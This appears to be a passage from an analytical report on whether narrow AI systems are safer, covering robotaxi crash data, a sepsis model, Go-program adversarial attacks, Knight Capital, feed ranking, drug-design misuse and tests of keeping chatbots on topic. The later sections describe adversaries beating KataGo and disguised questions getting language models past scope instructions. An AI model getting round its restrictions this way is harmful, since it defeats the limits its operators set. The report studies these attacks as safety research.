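The hardest part was counting crashes in the same way for both groups. Federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged which incidents a person would have reported:

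1. They began with 1,692 records from all self-driving companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes. They also dropped two with missing descriptions, which left 736.
3. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.
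4. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, and people drove about 222 billion. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent).

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
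|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

The difference may be smaller in San Francisco partly because the two figures cover different areas. Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. Denser areas generally have more crashes per mile, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage there.

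The study also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of that difference is because driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a careful driver.

### Waymo's newer figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo chose the method, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test of fatality rates would need 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is close to that, but the company says it has not yet driven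 enough to compare deaths alone.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Teoh and colleagues used a human injury-crash rate of 1.27 per million miles for the San Francisco area. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times that. Waymo raises the police figures by about half to allow for unreported injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The years and definitions also differ, but the weighting probably accounts for much of the gap.

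### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the service's 14 reported crashes happened over about 800,000 miles, and that its crash rate was four or eight times the human rate, depending on which estimate of the human rate is used.

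The "eight times" claim is based on a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which seems to count each collision once, although most collisions involve more than one driver. Waymo gives national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash about every 540,000 miles, but an individual driver is in one about every 304,000 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison for a fleet that has to report every crash involving one of its cars. TechSpot gives another estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles, which allows for unreported crashes.

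| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each collision counted once | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Each crashed vehicle counted | 304,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Unreported crashes included | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Tesla's cars look worse than human drivers in every comparison, even though safety monitors were there to prevent crashes. But the 14 crashes may include bumps that an ordinary driver would not report.

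Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) used federal reports to count 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September. The total including monitored cars was 43. The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate for Austin in the IIHS study. However, if human drivers would have reported fewer than about 30 per cent of those 24 crashes, Tesla's comparable rate would be below the human one.

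That share was 22 per cent in the IIHS sample, but it should now be higher because the government has since raised the threshold for company reports. Tesla's driverless cars therefore probably still crash more often than people do, though Motorhead did not sort the crashes in this way. Some of the crashes were very minor. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four crashes of Tesla's new Cybercab in driverless service happened at about 8 kilometres an hour or less.

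The cars had 15 driverless crashes in August and September, after three a month from May to July. Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse, but the fleet's mileage was also growing quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's total in late July. If both mileage figures are right, the rate fell from about 24 crashes per million miles to about 9. Tesla's claim of no notable incidents also depends on counting none of the nine crashes from May to July as "notable", and the company can define that word as it likes.

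Tesla also has employees drive its cars remotely, which can hide the limits of the cars' domain. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Waymo's remote staff give the car information, and Motorhead found no crash report from Waymo or its rival Zoox in which a remote person was driving. If a car regularly needs a person to drive it out of difficulty, the area where it can drive itself is smaller than the area on the company's map.

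### How much of the difference is due to the restriction?

A robotaxi company can lower its crash rate just by choosing easier streets. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. If a company's cars drove as well as the average local driver and it moved them all from San Francisco to Phoenix, its injury crashes per mile would fall by 71 per cent with no change to the software. People in San Francisco would still have to travel, though, and many would presumably drive.

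Comparing Waymo with local drivers removes much of this effect, since local drivers use the easier streets too, but some of it remains. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit, weather or time of day, and they acknowledge that the narrower environment could explain some of the difference.

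Easier roads probably aren't the main reason Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Easier roads should reduce both kinds of crash by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that the cars drive better. The evidence is limited, because it comes from 2 crashes of the first kind and 13 of the second.

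Waymo's results by city also suggest that its low injury-crash rate doesn't come mainly from easy streets. If it did, Waymo should do much worse in harder cities. The human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in the worst city as in the best, but Waymo's own rate varies by a factor of only 1.7. Its rate is lower in San Francisco, which has the highest human benchmark, than in Los Angeles.

The restriction may still help indirectly. A company that serves a few cities can map them in detail, test on the same streets its customers will use, and keep staff nearby to inspect the cars. Waymo also credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely. All of this would be harder for a car that could go anywhere. But much of Waymo's advantage may come from sensors and software that would work just as well without a boundary.

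No study has changed only where cars may drive themselves. A good experiment would run two fleets with the same cars, software and support, let one drive itself in fewer places, and compare their crashes on the roads both use. That would show whether the restriction improves the driving itself, beyond keeping cars out of difficult places.

Existing fleets show that confining cars to limited areas is not enough to make them safe. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran Level 4 cars in limited areas, and 36 of its 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less. Cruise never published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Cruise later lost its California permits for driverless cars, according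 to the California State Assembly, and its driverless programme closed.

### What happened when Waymo added cities and freeways

Waymo's safety record on city streets has not worsened as its service has grown. An older version of its safety page reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. Six months later, the total was 271.3 million miles, with Atlanta included, and the rate was 0.67, which implies a rate of about 0.6 for the 100 million miles added. At both dates, the rate was 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

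The reduction in serious injuries grew from 85 per cent at about 56 million miles (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*) to 92 per cent in December 2025 and 95 per cent in June 2026. Waymo was improving its software throughout this period. It also adds places in stages, testing first on closed courses and then on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its record therefore supports gradual expansion with testing, but is little evidence of what would happen if the company removed its boundaries all at once, since, for example, none of these cities gets much snow.

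Freeways were a different kind of expansion. They have no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, which makes them simpler than city streets in some ways, but cars travel faster and road crews close lanes at short notice. Waymo announced public freeway rides in November 2025, as reported in KGO's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). The events of the following year suggest that its cars were not ready for closures:

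- **May and June 2026:** Waymo paused freeway rides and then issued a recall. Its cars had driven past signs closing the ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.
- **29 July:** Waymo began to restore freeway rides, starting in Phoenix, as reported in Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.
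- **5 and 6 November:** Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.
- **11 November:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well.

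Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Road workers in a closed lane would still have good reason to worry, but the problem would not have appeared in crash statistics. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets.

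Waymo had not finished fixing its software, so it took freeways out of the domain as an interim remedy. A company that controls the domain can protect people from a known fault before its engineers understand how to correct it, which is probably the clearest safety benefit of having that control. But the protection lasts only as long as the restriction. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once, and after it worked on the problem and resumed them, its cars again entered closed lanes.

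### Failures inside the boundary

A company can keep its cars off every freeway because freeways are easy to mark on a map. A lane closure may last only one night, so the company can keep its cars out of every closed lane only if it learns of each closure in time or the cars recognise the cones. Flooding is a similar problem, because a street inside the domain in the morning can be under water by the afternoon. Earlier in 2026, Waymo issued a recall over flooding too.

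A domain's definition can also omit a condition because nobody thought to state it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests.

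Such a surge can greatly increase the number of staff needed. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, about 17 people can handle the work. If the lights fail and every car asks once every five minutes, the company needs 200. Even if each car can cross a single dark junction, the service could still fail because all the cars need help at once.

Other failures involve things found in any city. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and the company issued a recall in December 2025. The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but Waymo kept operating. Restricting the service by time of day would have prevented most of these violations, but Waymo would have lost its morning and afternoon customers.

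Teoh and colleagues note that federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a petition from the public alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review in October and has not yet decided whether to investigate fully.

Cars can cause harm without hitting anyone. A driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. In November, on the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo issued another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

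California now lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone during an emergency that driverless cars may not enter and that any already inside must leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). This could keep robotaxis away from a large fire, but an official would have to act very quickly to help an ambulance stuck for two minutes.

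## How do single-purpose systems still cause harm?

Most failures of driverless cars inside their permitted areas involved changed conditions, such as a flooded street or a lane closed for the night. Other single-purpose systems also fail when conditions change, but they cause harm in other ways too. A system can have a weakness that ordinary use never reveals, act too fast for anyone to intervene, or optimize for a target that differs from what people want. People can also deliberately use a properly working system to hurt others.

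None of the systems described below could have resisted being switched off, so the loss-of-control argument does not apply to them. A useful question in each case is whether a broader system would have done less harm, more harm or about the same.

### A sepsis model in unfamiliar hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. The model is very narrow. It applies a formula with fixed weights to a patient's records every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

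*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's predictions against the records of 38,455 stays at one hospital system, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

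At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, so only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. The model caught 33 per cent of cases, compared with the 18 per cent expected from picking the same number of stays at random. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. Only 183 had not received them in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient whom the model could have helped.

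The study did not measure whether anyone died because of the model. The likely harms are that staff feel reassured by a low score or start to ignore alerts because most are false.

Distribution shift is part of the explanation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of this model have found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. But the tests and Epic did not all define sepsis in the same way. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients.

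The model's inputs, which included antibiotic orders, may also have been a problem. A doctor usually orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so a prediction based on the order partly reflects her suspicion. Such a model can look accurate in a company's tests and still give the doctor little new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout.

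| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four places, so the second is clearly better. The second version still needs local testing, because Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Staff would also have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

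Many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still had the first.

A more general model probably would not have avoided these problems. A model that could read doctors' notes might have picked up signs that the formula missed, but it would still have used the same poor definition of sepsis. If anything, Epic's improvement came partly from making the model more specialised, since each hospital now has a version fitted to its own patients. It is unclear how much this helped, because Epic changed several things at once and all four health systems adjusted the model before using it.

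### Recalls of AI medical devices

Epic's model could be an unusually bad example, but recalls give a rough picture of AI medical devices in general. Nearly all of these devices do one job, such as finding a suspected stroke on a scan, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each one for a stated use.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent), typically about 15 months after authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched FDA records three months later and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43 per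 cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

Both groups looked at whether devices with less clinical testing had more recalls:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

These are Ren and colleagues' raw figures, and the link became much weaker after they adjusted for other features of the devices. They estimated that missing information raised the rate of recall by 39 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 16 per cent reduction to a 252 per cent increase. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with devices that lacked validation having 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A link in this direction is plausible in any case, because a clinical study can reveal faults before they affect patients.

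Designing a device for a narrow purpose does not prevent people from using it in other ways. Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the most common type of problem was usage rather than the algorithm. Usage problems, which cover people operating a device in ways its maker did not expect, affected 12 devices. Problems with software operation affected 11, and problems with output affected 10.

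A recall rate of around 5 per cent is weak evidence that the other 95 per cent of devices work well, because somebody has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall a device. A diagnostic program that is slightly worse than it should be may never be noticed. Epic's model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers showed how many cases it missed. The surest way to find such problems is to measure what happens to patients, which almost nobody has done. A 2026 article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

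None of these studies compares narrow devices with general ones, so they cannot show which kind is safer. They do show that a narrow task makes good testing possible but does not guarantee that it happens.

### Hidden weaknesses in a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human.

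Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's weights. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at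 a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched 10 million positions for each move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. The ring strategy is simple enough for expert human players to learn, and they have used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

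The huge number of games KataGo played against itself did not reveal this weakness, probably because both sides had the same blind spot and so were unlikely to exploit it. This example shows why a low failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve.

Fixing the weakness turned out to be hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each one, they trained a new adversary against the defended program, with these results when the program searched about 65,000 positions per move:

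| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add examples of the trap to its training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | 42% |
| A Go program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The winning attacks were all variations on the ring. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings rather than the general idea. One adversary also found an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then prevent it from capturing a stone in return.

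Programs with adversarial training almost never lost to the attacks they had trained against, and attackers needed more computing power to find new ones. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

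Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been an easy case for robustness. KataGo plays far better than people, an attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and the game itself requires withstanding an opponent. If narrowness and skill were enough to make a system robust, KataGo should have been robust.

A more general system would probably have been easier to attack overall, although its generality might have helped with this weakness. A human beginner can learn to watch for rings from a single sentence of advice, whereas KataGo has no way to receive advice. But general systems also have many hidden weaknesses, and a chatbot accepts any text, which gives an attacker far more to work with than a Go board does.

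Losing at Go harms nobody, but the same weakness would matter in a program that screens payments for fraud or email for malicious software, because people also look for inputs that fool those programs.

### Speed: Knight Capital

The clearest example of harm caused by speed involved ordinary software, not AI. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, used a routing program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market.

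On 1 August 2012, Knight's trading program received 212 small orders from customers. Over the next 45 minutes, a fault caused it to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want and lost more than $460 million.

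Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, explains how it happened:

1. Knight wrote new code for the router, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the servers. Nobody checked his work.
2. That server still had some old code. It had once included a feature that counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete.
3. Knight had since moved that feature to another part of the program, and had never tested whether the old code still worked without it.
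4. The new orders triggered the old code, which kept sending orders because it could not tell that it had already filled them.

Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. The SEC noted that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The earlier example of a program that destabilises an electricity grid was hypothetical, but Knight's router destabilised the firm in much the same way. The router had no goals and made no attempt to keep running, yet the firm lost control of its own money before anyone worked out what was wrong.

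Other firms' systems made the losses possible by accepting the trades. Each order looked normal to whoever received it, and the fault was visible only when the orders were taken together. This is common in automated markets, where one program's mistake becomes an input to many others within a fraction of a second.

The router's permission to trade without a limit contributed greatly to the outcome, and its narrowness made no difference. A separate program could have stopped the router within seconds by comparing the number of shares ordered with the number bought and cutting the connection when they diverged. Such a program needs no AI and is easy to check, like the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A more general system would have needed the same guard, and probably others.

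### The wrong target: ranking social media posts

A social media feed has a single purpose, to order the posts a user sees. Most large platforms do this by predicting engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm estimated the chance that a user would respond to a post in each of ten ways, such as replying, sharing it or staying on it for at least two minutes.

People engage with things they dislike. Suppose an algorithm ranks posts by predicted engagement and counts a reply as worth ten likes. A helpful post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15. An insulting post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.62. The algorithm ranks the insulting post higher, even if every reply is a complaint about it.

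In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in practice. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each one: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

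The comparison allows for people's own choices, since someone who follows a lot of angry accounts will see angry posts under any system. The researchers measured the algorithm's added effect in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
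| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 SD |

Most of these effects are modest. But users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, which suggests it was failing even to give people what they want.

The study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in anyone's views. The best evidence on lasting changes is a later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions.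 For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, according to the University of St.Gallen's summary. One likely reason is that people kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. This may also help explain why an earlier study, cited by Bocconi University, found no measurable effect from turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 election. That study could not show what turning the algorithm on had done.

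The worry is that a system that only orders posts can change its users' politics without their having asked for that. A shift to the right is not in itself a harm, and nor would a shift to the left be. The experiment compared two feeds, not two optimisation targets, so it cannot show how much of the change came from optimising engagement rather than from X's other choices.

Making the system more general would not have corrected its objective. A model that understood people better, if trained to maximise engagement, would presumably be better at finding whatever provokes them. A more general model could help a company that had already chosen a different objective. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, a general-purpose model, judge the same tweets, and its judgements led to broadly the same conclusions as the readers' did. A platform could therefore use a general model to recognise hostile posts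 and rank them lower.

Choosing a better target is difficult, though. The researchers also built a feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

### Misuse of models for drugs and genomes

A drug-design model can be dangerous even when it works correctly, unlike the systems discussed so far, which caused or could have caused harm because of some flaw.

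In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company reported an experiment with a model that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. The model's scoring normally penalised predicted toxicity. When they changed the scoring to reward it, the model proposed large numbers of molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous. They did not make any of the molecules, and producing a weapon would take much more than a prediction. But the company had built the model to help patients and had not previously thought of it as a hazard.

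The demonstration suggests that making a system narrow does not make it safe. A model must be able to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, so removing that ability would also remove the safety check on new medicines. A more general system would not have been safer, and might well have been more dangerous, because it could also have helped with other parts of a poisoner's plan.

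Developers have more options when dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA from every domain of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

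In their tests, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins function. BioNews reports that Evo 2 returned only random DNA when people prompted it for sequences from the excluded viruses. The model kept its other abilities and achieved state-of-the-art results on some mutations linked to human disease.

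This restriction targets a particular danger and leaves Evo 2 very broad within genetics. A much narrower model trained only on human viruses would be more worrying.

Evo 2's exclusion of viral sequences has two obvious limits. Its developers published the model's weights and training code, so other people can train it further on data of their own choosing. The exclusion also applies only to Evo 2. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model of viral proteins, notes that the developers of ESM3-open also filtered out viral sequences and that the AlphaFold 3 web server refuses certain viral proteins. The *Protein Set Transformer* team kept its own viral data and judged the risk to be low because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training set infect humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (2026) describes another group's model, built specifically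 for viruses in the hope of helping public health.

These teams may have made reasonable decisions, but someone who wants a dangerous model will look for the least restricted one. One developer's caution therefore protects people only to the extent that other developers share it.

### Which risks does narrowness leave untouched?

Restricting a system to one task does not prevent harm when the task itself is harmful or the system's target is badly chosen. A system that designs toxic molecules or maximises engagement already does only one thing, and making it narrower would not change that task. Narrowness also does not limit how fast a system acts or how much money, equipment or information it can access, as Knight Capital's trading failure showed.

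Changing conditions and hidden weaknesses are different, because engineers have a better chance of finding them when the task is narrow. Because Epic's model had only one task, Wong and colleagues could measure how many cases it missed. But hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model by then, and they were not required to test it this way first.

Narrowness may increase the risk of correlated errors, because a program that does one common job cheaply is easy to install in many places. If a single hospital uses a mediocre sepsis model, the problem is local and an attentive doctor might notice it. When hundreds of hospitals use the same model, it can miss thousands of cases in total but only a few at each hospital.

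## Can a general model be made narrow?

Epic's sepsis model and KataGo never had abilities outside their own tasks. But a company that wants a narrow product now often starts with a general language model and tries to restrict it. The methods range from giving the model a written instruction, which leaves the model itself unchanged, to building a smaller network meant to keep only the skills the company wants.

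| Method | What it changes | What happens to the other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation | They remain |
| Filters | Which requests or answers get through | They remain |
| Limited tools | What the model can affect | They remain, with less reach |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | The model's habits | They mostly remain |
| Unlearning | How the network processes a subject | They usually remain in a suppressed form |
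| Pretraining data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Many never develop, but retraining can add them |
| Pruning and distillation | The size and structure of the network | Uncertain, because few researchers have tested them |

### Instructions and filters

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions alone keep a model on topic. The researchers wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank's helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each set described the assistant's job, listed what it should and shouldn't answer, gave examples and warned about attempts to trick it. The researchers then asked questions about the job, 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to look relevant.

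| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Even at Claude Opus 4.1's refusal rate of 95.2 per cent, someone who could disguise a question in 20 independent ways would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

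One lapse also made others more likely. After Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for such questions fell from 69 to 3 per cent. Adding a reminder of the instructions after the user's question sometimes helped a lot. Across all the assistants, it raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent, but it also made Gemma 3 (27B) refuse 63 per cent of the questions it was supposed to answer, up from 26 per cent.

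Wording the boundaries better may not help much. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect stated boundaries while pursuing a goal, compared stating them in a casual message with stating them as a formal list of rules. Across eight models, the choice changed the rate of violations by about 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rate differed by more than 50 points between models.

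A company can also add a separate program that screens requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a filter that needs only examples of permitted requests, so nobody has to list everything forbidden. The filter can reject other requests or send them elsewhere. According to the paper, such a filter may let some off-topic requests through and may wrongly reject requests from some groups of users more often than those from others.

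### Limited tools and permissions

Withholding tools follows the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. This works well when each tool does one thing, but it is much weaker when a tool is general. For example, a web browser that can look up a parcel can also fill in a form on another company's website.

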